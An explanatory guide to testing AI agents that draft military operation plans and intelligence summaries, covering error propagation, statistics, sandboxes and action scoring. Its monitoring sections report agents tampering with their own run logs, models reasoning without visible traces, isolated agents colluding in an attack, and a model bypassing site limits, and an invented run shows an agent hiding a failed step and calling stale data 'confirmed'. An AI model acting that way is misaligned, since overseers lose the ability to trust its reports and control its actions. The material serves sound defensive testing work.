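# Testing AI agents for military staff work: how to check AI-drafted operation plans and intelligence summaries

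## What AI agents draft for military staffs and why the drafts are hard to check

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information, make plans and write orders for a commander. They mostly produce text, such as analyses of a task, options for carrying it out, orders to subordinate units and summaries of what the enemy is doing. Armed forces now use generative AI, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to draft some of that text and combine the data it draws on. Testing such a tool means checking, both before and while officers rely on it, whether its drafts are correct and complete enough to act on. This is harder than testing software that writes code, in large part because of the nature of staff work.

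### One task, from higher order to operation order

A staff divides its work by subject. In a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, one section tracks the enemy, another plans and runs operations, and others handle supply, communications and engineering. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) breaks the work of a Pentagon staff officer into five stages: a requirement arrives, someone assigns it, an officer analyses it, the analysis becomes a paper or a decision brief, and somebody follows it through. Canter observes that some requirements are predictable and codified, while others arrive by word of mouth or half formed. This is probably also true in a brigade, although a brigade works faster and closer to the fighting.

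In an invented example, a division orders one of its brigades to seize two bridges over a river by dawn in three days, so that a tank brigade can cross behind it and attack north. The order is forty pages long, with annexes on engineering, supply, artillery and the enemy, and comes with about two hundred intelligence reports. These documents make up the planning packet, the basis for everything the staff (or an AI tool) will write.

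The staff starts with mission analysis, studying its orders and the situation to define the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Officers list the tasks that the division has set explicitly and those it has only implied. For instance, the division did not tell the brigade to keep the bridges fit for tanks, but the attack is pointless if tanks can't cross them. The officers also separate facts from assumptions, note the limits on time and forces, and summarise the result in a mission statement of one or two sentences. An AI tool can do much of the reading, summarise the annexes, extract each task with a reference to its paragraph, and draft the mission statement.

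The staff then develops courses of action, which are possible ways of carrying out the mission. In one, separate battalions attack the two bridges at the same time. In another, nearly the whole brigade attacks the eastern bridge, where the enemy looks weaker, and takes the western one later. The staff tests each option against the enemy's likely moves, on a map or in a computer simulation, and compares the options for speed, losses and risk. The commander then chooses one. An AI tool can propose options, argue the enemy's side and prepare the simulation. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a Breaking Defense item promoting an eBook by the AI company Scale AI, reports that such tools cut the work of preparing a simulation from weeks of specialist coding to hours.

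The chosen option becomes an operation order, the formal document in which the commander tells subordinate units what to do, when and why. The order has its own annexes, which are repetitive to write. In *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* (Belfer Center, 2024), two officers, Rich Farnell and Kira Coffey, forecast that AI would save hundreds of working hours per planning cycle on such orders, but they had not measured any savings.

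Meanwhile, the intelligence section keeps writing intelligence summaries, which are short accounts, drawn from many reports, of what it knows and judges about the enemy. An AI tool can combine data as well as condense it, for example by recognising that a drone video, a patrol's message and a radio intercept all concern the same column of vehicles. Of all this work, language models were best suited from the start to plain summarising. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, had Microsoft's Copilot summarise a handbook and a mission report, and it did well, even though it used GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now old.

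Other branches have their own versions of the sequence. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, a joint programme of the US Air Force and MIT, describes a tool that drafts plans and reports for teams defending military networks. These teams can take three to four months to plan. The user accepts or rejects each change the tool proposes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has worked through two other possible uses, resupplying artillery units with ammunition and planning daily air sorties on a 72-hour cycle.

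### Chatbots and agents

An officer who pastes the engineer annex into a chatbot and asks for a summary gets one answer. The chatbot has only the text the officer supplied, and the officer decides what to do next.

An agent receives a goal and works towards it in several steps. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) defines an agent as a model wrapped in "tools, memory, planning loops". If a brigade's planners ask an agent for three courses of action, it may search the division's document store, ask a second agent about enemy strength and a third about fuel, feed their answers to a simulator, read the result and revise the options. The planners may see nothing until the options appear.

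A tester can check a chatbot's summary of an annex by comparing it with the annex. An agent's course of action is harder to check because it also depends on which documents its search returned, which numbers went into the simulator and how one agent worded its findings for the next. Two runs of the same request may go through different steps. The plan can also miss the commander's intent if that intent wasn't conveyed clearly to the agents. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool whose researchers call communicating intent clearly to machines a major scientific hurdle. Their tool lets leaders direct the agents by drawing on a shared map.

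### How an early mistake travels

In this example, the AI tool makes one small mistake at the start of the brigade's work. The division's engineers note in their annex that flood damage has cut the safe load of the eastern bridge to 40 tonnes. The tanks due to cross behind the brigade weigh more than 60 tonnes. The tool summarises the annex as "both bridges standing and open to vehicles", which is true but leaves out the load limit.

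The mission analysis then lists two usable crossings as a fact. Because it treats the bridges as equal, attacking over the weakly held eastern one looks like the better option. The simulator is given two sound bridges as input and returns a quick success, and its figures make the choice look tested. The commander picks the eastern option. The operation order moves the engineer company, with its bridging equipment, to the back of the column and schedules the tanks to cross the eastern bridge. The intelligence section has few drones, so it points them where the attack will go. Its next summary describes the western bank as quiet, although nobody has looked there.

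A reviewer who compares these documents with one another will find that they agree, because they all come from the same sentence. The error can be found only by checking the engineers' annex. Human staffs have always made this sort of mistake, but several people handle the material between the annex and the order, and one of them may know what a tank weighs and catch the error. An agent can work from the annex to the order before any officer reads the drafts.

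### What US headquarters were using in late 2026

The best-known American systems differ in purpose, and the public evidence about them is uneven.

GenAI.mil is a general-purpose portal that gives US service members, defence civilians and contractors access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 for back-office work and other tasks. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that it offers some 3 million people Google's Gemini and, since the end of August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. On 22 September, the defence official James Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about half a million did so nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). Within two days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham,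 2026) cited a senior official for the higher figure in its title. A portal cannot have more users in one week than it has had in total, so one of the numbers is out of date or counts something else.

User numbers are poor evidence about staff work, and so is the Pentagon's count of 100,000 agents built by its workforce on the portal by spring. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official with access who said in September, "I can't build agents." Access may vary between offices, or people may use the word "agent" loosely, even for a saved prompt. Another official told Vincent that the team had a standing instruction to put every product through AI at least once before it came into the office, partly to force people to learn the skill.

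Thunderforge is closer to the brigade example, though it serves much larger headquarters. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, launched it with Scale AI in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) listed its first uses, at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe, as campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment. IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes several agents that criticise a plan from the standpoints of different military domains and flag weaknesses the planners have missed. The designers also meant Thunderforge to query internal databases and run simulations. The Pacific command tried some of these functions in June 2025, in an exercise where the headquarters staff plays against a simulated enemy. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) identifies the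 exercise as Pacific Sentry.

By October 2026, *Media Monitor* reported that Thunderforge was deployed at both commands. That report and the performance figure accompanying it rest on promotional material for a Scale AI eBook, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. The digest credits an unnamed "leading defense research organization" with finding that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, but the eBook's advertisement describes the 36% as a saving in total planning time. Mission analysis is only one step of planning, and a gain there need not carry over to the other steps.

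The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, brings data from many sources together on one map display. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives 179 sources for the US command in the Middle East in 2024. The system is best known for speeding up targeting, but staffs also use it to sort intelligence, and it generates courses of action for strike units, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Every US combatant command had it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. The Marine Corps widened its access from 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand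 Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

Until this year, Anthropic's model Claude did part of Maven's analysis. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) recounts that US Central Command used Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused and then designated the company a supply chain risk. Vincent reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Early in October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

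Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael went further, saying that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Both men have a stake in how the change is judged, and user preference and speed don't show whether the summaries are right. The model inside a staff tool can evidently change within months while the tool keeps its name, so testers would need to recheck for ChatGPT or Grok whatever they had learned about Claude's drafts.

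### No answer key

Someone testing an AI tool that writes software can run the program and see whether it works, but there is no correct plan for the two bridges to compare a draft with. Two good staffs would give the commander different plans, and experienced officers would argue over them because one accepts more risk to gain speed. A draft can look nothing like an expert's solution and be just as sound, or match it almost line for line but omit the load limit. People who grade AI-drafted plans, as with the benchmark MA-Bench, have to decide in advance what a sound draft must contain, which is itself a matter of judgement.

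Events seldom show whether a plan was sound, either. Headquarters write many plans that nobody carries out. When a plan does go ahead, the enemy, the weather and luck also affect the result, and nobody can rerun the battle with the other plan. If the enemy abandons the river on the second night, the brigade takes both bridges and the tanks happen to use the western one, the staff will record a flawed plan as a success.

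Intelligence summaries come closer to having an answer key, because a checker can trace a stated fact to the report it came from. The checker can't do the same for the judgement that the enemy will withdraw, or for the decision that six of the two hundred reports belong in the summary.

Omissions are the worst problem because nothing on the page prompts the reader to question them, as a false sentence might. Rough prose in a hasty human draft is often a clue that something is missing, but a language model writes equally smoothly whether or not it has left something out. One good draft also doesn't guarantee that the next will be good. Johansson and Riihonen repeated a conversation with Copilot on another day and got different suggestions for no apparent reason. Newer models are far more capable but still uneven. Nichols cites evaluation results in which Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour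 robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had managed.

To check a draft thoroughly, an officer has to read many of the two hundred reports that the staff used the tool to avoid reading, and the deadline is the same. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. An officer shows this bias by approving the brigade's mission analysis because it reads well, without opening the engineers' annex. A brigade three days from an attack is under a good deal of stress, and Canter lists surrender to automation bias under high stress among the dangers of automating staff work.

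## Deciding what a tool must prove

The claim that a tool "helps planners" can't be tested, because almost any result fits it. If the staff finishes sooner, the tool's defenders can say it helped, and if the staff takes longer, they can say the officers were being thorough. Before anyone sees a draft, someone has to write down a version of the claim that a particular result would count against.

### Turning a vague claim into a test

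For the brigade with the two bridges, a tester would first narrow the task from "planning", which is too broad, to mission analysis, which has a clear start and finish. It starts when the division's order arrives and ends when the commander receives a mission statement and a list of tasks and limits.

Who uses the tool matters as much. A major who has planned several river crossings will notice gaps that a lieutenant won't, and a vendor's engineer who knows how to word requests may get better drafts than either. The claim must also be clear about whether it covers the tool's own drafts or the staff's work with the tool, because a tool could write mediocre drafts and still speed up a good staff. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes a US programme, MYSTIC DEPOT, that asked companies for ways to compare people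 alone, AI alone and the two together.

The data should resemble what the brigade will receive, including contradictory reports and badly scanned annexes. The time allowed should include checking, since a draft produced in ten minutes may take four hours to verify. The baseline should be comparable officers doing the same task without the tool, to the same deadline. Without these details a number means little, as with Scale AI's 36%.

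With invented figures, the finished claim might read as follows:

- Four trained brigade officers using the tool complete a mission analysis in four hours, checking included, from an order of up to 60 pages and up to 250 reports. Comparable officers without the tool take six.
- The tool's drafts, before any officer corrects them, contain no critical error in 300 drafts from 300 unrelated planning packets.

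These are really two claims, and they need two tests. The tool could pass on speed and fail on errors.

All this should be settled before the test because a team can reargue any of the terms once it has seen the results. If its tool misses one load limit, the team may decide that the packet was unrealistic, or that the error was minor because an engineer would have noticed it. Either explanation could be true, but a team that wants its tool to pass has a motive to accept it even if it is false.

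### Five criteria for a course of action

Military doctrine supplies part of the standard for a plan. Under the US manual *Joint Planning* (JP 5-0), planners screen each course of action against five criteria. US Army doctrine uses almost the same list but calls the "adequate" criterion "suitable". Software can check part of each criterion, and officers have to judge the rest.

| Criterion | What the course of action must do | What software can check | What officers must judge |
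|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance | Whether the plan covers every task in the higher order | Whether those tasks would achieve what the commander wants |
| Feasible | Work with the time, space and resources available | March times, fuel, ammunition, vehicle weights against bridge loads | Whether tired troops could keep up that pace under fire |
| Acceptable | Gain enough to justify its cost and risk | Whether estimated losses stay below a limit the commander has set | Whether the bridges are worth those losses |
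| Distinguishable | Differ significantly from the other options | Whether the main effort, sequence or units differ | Whether the differences would matter in the fight |
| Complete | Answer who, what, when, where, why and how | Whether each element is present | Whether a subordinate could act on it |

Feasibility is the most mechanical of the five, but the arithmetic depends on its inputs, so the tester has to check the calculation and compare its inputs with the engineers' annex.

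Checking distinguishability is harder to automate than it looks. A language model can describe one plan in three different wordings, and a program that compares wording will count three plans. Comparing which unit goes where, and in what order, is better, although an officer may still find that two options don't differ in practice.

Acceptability is mostly a matter of judgement. Two competent commanders can disagree about how many casualties a bridge is worth, so a test needs verdicts from several officers and a rule, agreed in advance, for what to do when they disagree.

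The staff uses the five criteria to remove unworkable options before comparing the rest. An option can pass all five and still be the worst of those left. The criteria also don't cover everything the tool writes. Intelligence summaries, for example, have to meet other standards.

### Sorting errors by consequence

It makes more sense to sort errors by what could happen if nobody corrected them than to count them, because a count gives a misspelt name the same weight as a missing load limit. On one workable scale, a minor error briefly delays the reader, a serious one causes wasted work or a worse decision that the staff can recover from, and a critical one could cause the mission to fail, cause needless deaths or lead the unit to break the law.

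The severity of an error depends on where it appears in the draft as well as on its type. A wrong unit name is usually minor. If the draft misnames a battalion in the list of recipients, somebody will work out who was meant. The same mistake in the paragraph that assigns tasks could send the bridging equipment to the wrong bridge, and would then be critical.

Missing a legal restraint is a critical error in nearly every case. Suppose the division forbids artillery fire within 500 metres of a hospital near the western bridge, and the tool leaves the rule out of the operation order. The error should still be graded critical even if nobody fires near the hospital, because the draft did nothing to prevent it.

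Severity is harder to grade when a summary states an unconfirmed report as fact. For example, a villager tells a patrol that the enemy's tanks have left, and the summary reads "enemy armour has withdrawn". Standards for intelligence writing exist partly to prevent this mistake. It might be serious if the sentence is only background, but critical if the commander leaves the anti-tank weapons behind because of it. Graders can't tell which from the sentence alone, so whoever builds the packet should mark in advance the facts that a decision depends on.

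An average score can hide a critical error. A draft that gets 99 of 100 items right but omits the load limit scores 99%. The benchmark MA-Bench uses severity weights, which help, but in any weighted average enough correct detail can offset a fatal mistake. Setting a separate limit for each severity level avoids this. For instance, the test could allow no critical errors, at most one serious error in ten drafts, and no more minor errors than the officers can fix in the time allowed.

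### What official guidance asks for

*GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), from the US defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), introduces questions, assessments and tools that project leaders work through at each stage of a generative AI product's life. The kit includes a screening guide for deciding whether generative AI suits the need, and 33 tools that CDAO added to an earlier kit for AI in general. CDAO describes the kit as a technical resource for a "federated approach", which in practice seems to let each project set its own pass mark.

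*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the Department of Defense's formal rules for operational testing of AI-enabled systems, which means realistic trials with the people who will use them. It expressly excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, but one of its rules would still suit a planning tool. The rule requires testers to keep a separate set of test data that has no items in common with the developers' data, and not to share it with the developers.

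The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier testing, while engineers are still building the system. In slides presenting the guidebook, CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, says that comprehensive testing "is no longer feasible for many AI components". Testers can try only a sample of the situations a staff might face, and have to infer the tool's limits and risks in the others.

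*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that each US service's test authority sets its own sample sizes, accepted statistical methods and required adversarial scenarios. No joint standard sets the acceptable level of risk, and the services do not automatically give weight to one another's certifications. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, Congress ordered the defence department to create a team to develop a standardised assessment framework. Courtney gives June 2026 as the deadline for setting up the team.

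The British rules come closer to a test specification. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, explicitly covers tools that develop courses of action. It exempts common office assistants such as Copilot when what they produce carries little risk. The same assistant could therefore be exempt when an officer uses it to tidy a leave roster but, on a sensible reading, covered when the officer uses it to summarise the engineers' annex.

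Under JSP 936, project teams must define performance targets for the conditions in which staffs will use the tool, then show that the tool meets them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. They must test boundary conditions and realistic edge cases, and show that the tool behaves safely when inputs fall outside its intended conditions. For the brigade, such inputs might include an order with a missing annex or a packet twice the usual length. The ministry also recommends, but does not mandate, that each requirement include "meaningful measures of acceptable performance".

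Where AI replaces human work, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts the argument that the risk is no greater than before. This is reasonable, but it requires knowing what the risk was. A headquarters that has never counted how often its officers miss a load limit would have to test them before it could make this argument about an AI tool.

The current public version of the directive is 1.1, from November 2024. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, so one is now due. It admits that much of the directive is an "aiming point", because supporting tools are still in development. Part 2, which contains the risk assessment toolkit, is not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a guide for defence project teams. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) adds that the ministry's documentation describes each AI product in different terms, so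 buyers have no common vocabulary for matching products to consistent test criteria.

JSP 936 gives no number for "confidence that matches the risk", and the ministry declines to provide a scale, so a tester has to work one out.

### How many drafts are enough

Suppose the tool writes 30 drafts from 30 unrelated packets, and the graders find no critical error. The true error rate could still be well above zero. A tool that makes a critical error in 5% of its drafts has about a 21% chance of producing 30 without one (0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times). At an error rate of 10%, the chance is about 4%.

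When a test finds no errors, the usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would have a 5% chance of happening. If p is the rate and n the number of independent drafts, the tester solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is 9.5% for 30 clean drafts and 1.0% for 300. It is roughly three divided by the number of drafts, so bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean drafts.

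A tool that produces 30 drafts without a critical error could still make one in about every tenth draft. At that rate, a headquarters that issues an order a day would get about three drafts a month with critical errors, before anyone checks them. A trial of 30 drafts can expose a bad tool, but it can't show that a tool is safe enough for orders that nobody reads closely.

One critical error in 30 drafts raises the upper bound on the true error rate to about 15%, and a team that allows one such error needs about 470 drafts to get the bound down to 1%. A strict rule can also reject decent tools, which developers will want to know before they agree to the test. If the pass mark is no critical errors in 300 drafts, a tool with a true error rate of 1% will pass only about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% about 74% of the time.

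Showing that the tool is better than a human staff takes even more work. If officers make a critical error in 10% of their drafts and the tool in 5%, a conventional comparison needs around 430 drafts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No brigade has time to write that many mission analyses for a trial.

Running one packet many times is no substitute for testing different packets. An agent can write 300 drafts from one packet overnight, but they all share the same annexes, enemy and traps. Suppose the tool always fails when a load limit appears only in a scanned table, and one packet in ten has such a table. A tester who picks one packet at random and runs it 300 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. With 30 different packets, that chance falls to about 4%.

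Packets that look different can also overlap. If one retired colonel writes all 30 from the same template, the load limit may appear in the same paragraph every time. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) proposes an initial set of factors and conditions to vary when testing military systems built on language models. Such a list helps a tester spread the packets across situations that could change the result.

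Writing 300 unrelated packets of 200 reports each would mean writing 60,000 reports, so a tester may settle for 30 scenarios with ten variations of each. Survey statisticians calculate how many independent drafts such a sample is equivalent to as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of drafts, m is the number per scenario, and r measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.5, the 300 drafts count as about 55 independent ones, and a test with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 5% instead of 1%. The tester can't estimate r from a test with no failures, because every result is the same, and so has to assume a value and justify it.

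Each draft must also give the tool a chance to make the error being tested. If only 40 of 300 unrelated packets contain a legal restraint, the tool has only 40 chances to miss one. Even if it misses none, the upper bound on its miss rate for legal restraints is about 7%.

Repeated runs show how consistent the tool is. If it leaves out the load limit in three of ten drafts from the same packet, a staff that asks for only one draft may never learn of the problem.

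## Building a test environment for agents

An agent that drafts an operation order searches databases, runs simulators and saves files. Testing it several hundred times on a working headquarters network would be too risky, because one bad run could overwrite the order that a brigade is about to follow. Testers therefore use a test environment, or sandbox, an isolated system with controlled data and tools. Courtney notes that the US Congress has provided for such environments in the defence department.

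The sandbox has to resemble a working headquarters closely enough for the agent to search, simulate and save as it would there, and has to record each step the agent takes.

### The parts of a sandbox

The computers in the sandbox should have no route to the live military network or the internet. To test a commercial model, which usually runs on somebody else's servers, the tester can install a copy inside the sandbox or allow a single connection that carries only requests to the model and its replies. The tester should also isolate runs from one another so that one agent can't find another's half-finished order and copy it.

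With synthetic data, the tester knows the right answers. For the two bridges, the tester first writes a private list of facts: the eastern bridge carries 40 tonnes, the division forbids artillery fire near the hospital, and an enemy tank company leaves the western bank at two in the morning on the second night. The tester then writes reports based on these facts. In one, a drone films six vehicles on a road. In another, a patrol hears engines but names the wrong village. A third is a radio intercept that arrives eight hours late. The tester notes which fact lies behind each report and whether the report is accurate, but shows the agent only the reports.

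The list should also record what a careful reader could have known at each hour. If the intercept arrives after the deadline, no reader could confirm in time that the tanks had left. A grader who compared the summary only with the enemy's true position would then mark down a sound judgement.

Invented reports tend to be too tidy. Testers can instead use sanitised data, meaning real reports from past exercises or operations with the names, places and sources changed. These contain the misspellings and contradictions that a staff meets in practice. But perhaps nobody knows what was true at the time, and the changes can introduce new errors, for example when someone moves a village in the text but not on the map. Testers may also have to convert another service's data before they can use it, because, as Courtney observes, the US services label and format their data differently.

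A reasonable compromise is to use sanitised reports as background and invent the reports containing the facts on which the decision depends. The invented reports must look like the others, or the agent may pick out the important ones by their style. Some packets can also include planted instructions, to test whether the agent obeys text it was only supposed to read.

Stand-in tools take the place of real databases and simulators. A stand-in for the engineers' database is a small program that accepts the same requests as the real one but holds a few dozen bridges and returns whatever the tester has chosen. It should copy the original's faults as well as its functions, including the slow replies and cryptic error messages. The tester can also make it fail on purpose:

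- It returns an error message.
- It doesn't reply at all.
- It replies with a record that is three weeks old.
- It returns an empty list, as though the search had worked and found nothing.

An empty list is probably the most dangerous search result. An agent that searches for minefields near the eastern bridge and gets no results may write that there are none, when the search failed only because the database spells the bridge's name differently.

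Permissions should be as narrow as the task allows. An agent writing an order needs to read the division's documents and save a draft in one folder, but it doesn't need to edit the division's order or send anything to a battalion. If the tester removes the "send" function, the agent can't misuse it, but the tester won't learn whether it would have tried. A dummy function that records the attempt and sends nothing is more informative, if the real tool will have a send function.

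The sandbox should write the log in a place that the agent can't edit, because the tester has to check the agent's own account of its work. A full log includes the time of each action, the exact request and reply, every file opened or changed, and every message between agents. It also includes the model's version and settings, because without them nobody can repeat the run after an update.

Finally, the tester resets everything between runs, including the agent's memory, saved drafts and temporary files. An agent that finds yesterday's order in a folder is no longer doing the same task, and its result isn't independent of the earlier one, even if the statistical analysis treats it that way. If the real tool will remember its work from one day to the next, the tester can run a week of planning without a reset, but should count that week as one run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a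 government body that tests advanced models, says it has made parts of its evaluation software open source, so a military team needn't write all of its test software from scratch.

### From a folder of documents to a live headquarters

Testers can move a tool through four stages, each closer to real staff work and harder to grade.

| Stage | What the agent gets | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
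|---|---|---|---|
| Document-only test | A planning packet and no tools | Whether the model reads, extracts and writes accurately | How the agent searches, and what it does when a tool fails |
| Simulated tools | The packet and stand-ins for databases and simulators | Poor choices of steps, unreported failures, changes outside the task | Faults peculiar to the real software and data |
| Classified copy | A separate copy of the real system, with its data and access rules | Misread formats, wrong access rights, searches that are too slow | How the agent copes while events are still unfolding |
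| Beside a live staff | Live data as they arrive, with drafts that the staff doesn't see | Trouble with late, missing or contradictory data | What officers would do with the drafts, and often whether a draft was right |

The first stage is easy to repeat on hundreds of packets, and it is more useful when the tester runs the same packets through the second. An agent that misses the 40-tonne limit even when the tester hands it the engineers' annex has a reading problem, while one that misses the limit only when it has to find the annex has a search problem, which a better model may not fix. It helps if the tester can change one part at a time, as researchers can with the swappable components of the U.S. Army's COA-GPT.

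A classified copy of the real system can expose problems that the makers of the stand-ins didn't think of. The real database might give some bridge loads in tonnes and others as military load classes, or the agent's account might lack access to the intelligence folder. The tester can insert an invented operation into the copy, so that the correct answer is known while the agent uses the real software. But the copy only represents one system. Courtney describes US Army computers ranging from cloud systems at bases to disconnected devices in the field, and an agent that works in the cloud may lose many of its tools on a disconnected device.

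To test an agent alongside a live staff, testers give it the same data at the same time as the staff and withhold its drafts until the work is over. The agent must have read-only access, and testers should check that its searches don't slow the real databases. Officers must not see the drafts, even informally, because once a planner has glanced at the agent's course of action, the staff's plan is no longer an independent comparison.

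Because this stage has no list of true facts to grade against, officers who took no part in the planning have to judge any differences between the agent's order and the staff's, preferably without knowing which one the agent wrote.

A less obvious problem grows with time, because each day's data depend on what the staff decided earlier. Suppose the agent's plan would have sent every drone to the eastern bridge, but the staff sends two to the western bank and finds a tank company there. The agent's next summary looks good because it includes that report, which would not exist if the headquarters had followed the agent's plan. The comparison is therefore fairest for single products, such as one morning's intelligence summary, and least fair for a sequence of decisions.

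Going through the stages in sequence makes failures easier to diagnose. When an agent produces a bad order while working with a live staff, the cause could be the model, the data, the network or a combination. The tester can recreate the conditions of the failed run with the simulated tools and change them one by one.

### Scoring the agent's actions

With a log, the tester can grade how the agent worked separately from the document it produced. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes monitoring as examining a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. For a staff tool, four things are worth scoring.

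The tester lists in advance the sources that a competent officer would consult, and a program checks whether the agent opened them. Opening a source doesn't prove that the agent used it, so the tester can also alter the source and run the task again. If the tester raises a bridge's weight limit in an annex from 40 tonnes to 80 and the crossing plan doesn't change, the agent probably ignored the annex.

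A program compares every file before and after the run to find what the agent changed. Any change outside the draft folder counts against the agent, even if it looks like an improvement. For example, an agent that corrects a date in the division's order may be right about the date, but the change still counts against it because the brigade doesn't own that document.

To check whether the agent stayed within its task, the tester should count attempts to go beyond it as well as successes, so the log has to include refused requests. Deciding what falls outside the task takes some judgement. An agent planning a road move may have good reason to look at fuel stocks, but none to open medical records. Asking a neighbouring brigade to clear the road would be sensible for an officer with the authority to do so, but the agent may not have that authority. The tester should write these boundaries into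 the agent's instructions before the run.

The test should check whether the agent reported any failed step. The warning has to appear where the officer will read it, because a commander who sees only the order won't see a line in a technical log.

Like the severity levels for errors, each of these scores needs its own limit instead of being averaged with the others. For example, a test might allow a few unnecessary searches but no changes outside the draft folder.

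Testers will also want to keep the reasoning that many models write out as they work, because it can explain why an agent took a strange step. It is poor evidence that nothing went wrong, however, because models can do more and more reasoning without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. One of its measures was how well models solve mathematics problems without showing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. Choosing between two bridges may well need less reasoning than that, so an agent could make such a choice without writing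 down why.

The same news report says that OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own runs, which is a good reason to keep the log where an agent can't access it.

Long logs are tedious to read. AISI has released an open-source tool called Transect that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to look at closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. Simple programs can also do a good part of the sorting, for example by listing every failed request whose subject appears in the final draft.

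### A sound order from a faulty run

In this invented run, the tester asks an agent to write the part of the brigade's order that schedules the tanks' crossing. The packet includes the engineers' annex, which gives a 40-tonne limit for the eastern bridge but no figure for the western one, because the engineers hadn't reached it when they wrote the annex. The western bridge's current limit is in the engineers' database, but the tester has set the stand-in for that database not to reply.

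The agent produces a clear order that sends the tanks, which weigh more than 60 tonnes, over the western bridge and includes the line "western bridge confirmed at 70 tonnes". The private list of facts also gives 70 tonnes. An officer who grades only the document finds the right bridge, the right figure and a workable timetable, and gives it nearly full marks.

| Time | What the agent did | What came back |
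|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Opened the division's order and the engineers' annex | A limit for the eastern bridge, none for the western |
| 09:05 | Asked the engineers' database for the western bridge's limit | No reply after 30 seconds |
| 09:06 | Repeated the request | No reply after 30 seconds |
| 09:07 | Searched the document store for the western bridge | A road survey, four years old, giving 70 tonnes |
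| 09:15 | Ran the movement simulator with 70 tonnes | A successful crossing in 95 minutes |
| 09:31 | Saved the order in the draft folder | File saved |

Most of this is good work. The agent looked in the right place, tried again, found another source and changed nothing it shouldn't have. But it didn't report the failed request, and the word "confirmed" is false because no current source had confirmed anything and the survey predates the flood. A sound draft would have given the figure and said how old it was, mentioned that the database was unavailable, and asked for an engineer patrol to inspect the bridge before the tanks moved.

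The tester then changes one fact. In the second version, the flood has also weakened the western bridge, lowering its limit to 50 tonnes, and the database still doesn't reply. The agent sees the same information as before, so it may well write the same order, but this time the graders find a critical error. The action score is the same for both runs because the agent behaved the same way. A grade based on the document alone changes, because it depends partly on whether an old survey happens to be right.

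Testers need to cause such failures deliberately because they are otherwise too rare to measure. If the important request fails in one run out of 50, 300 runs will contain only about six failures. Making it fail in 60 unrelated packets gives the tester ten times as many failures to score.

### When isolation fails

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

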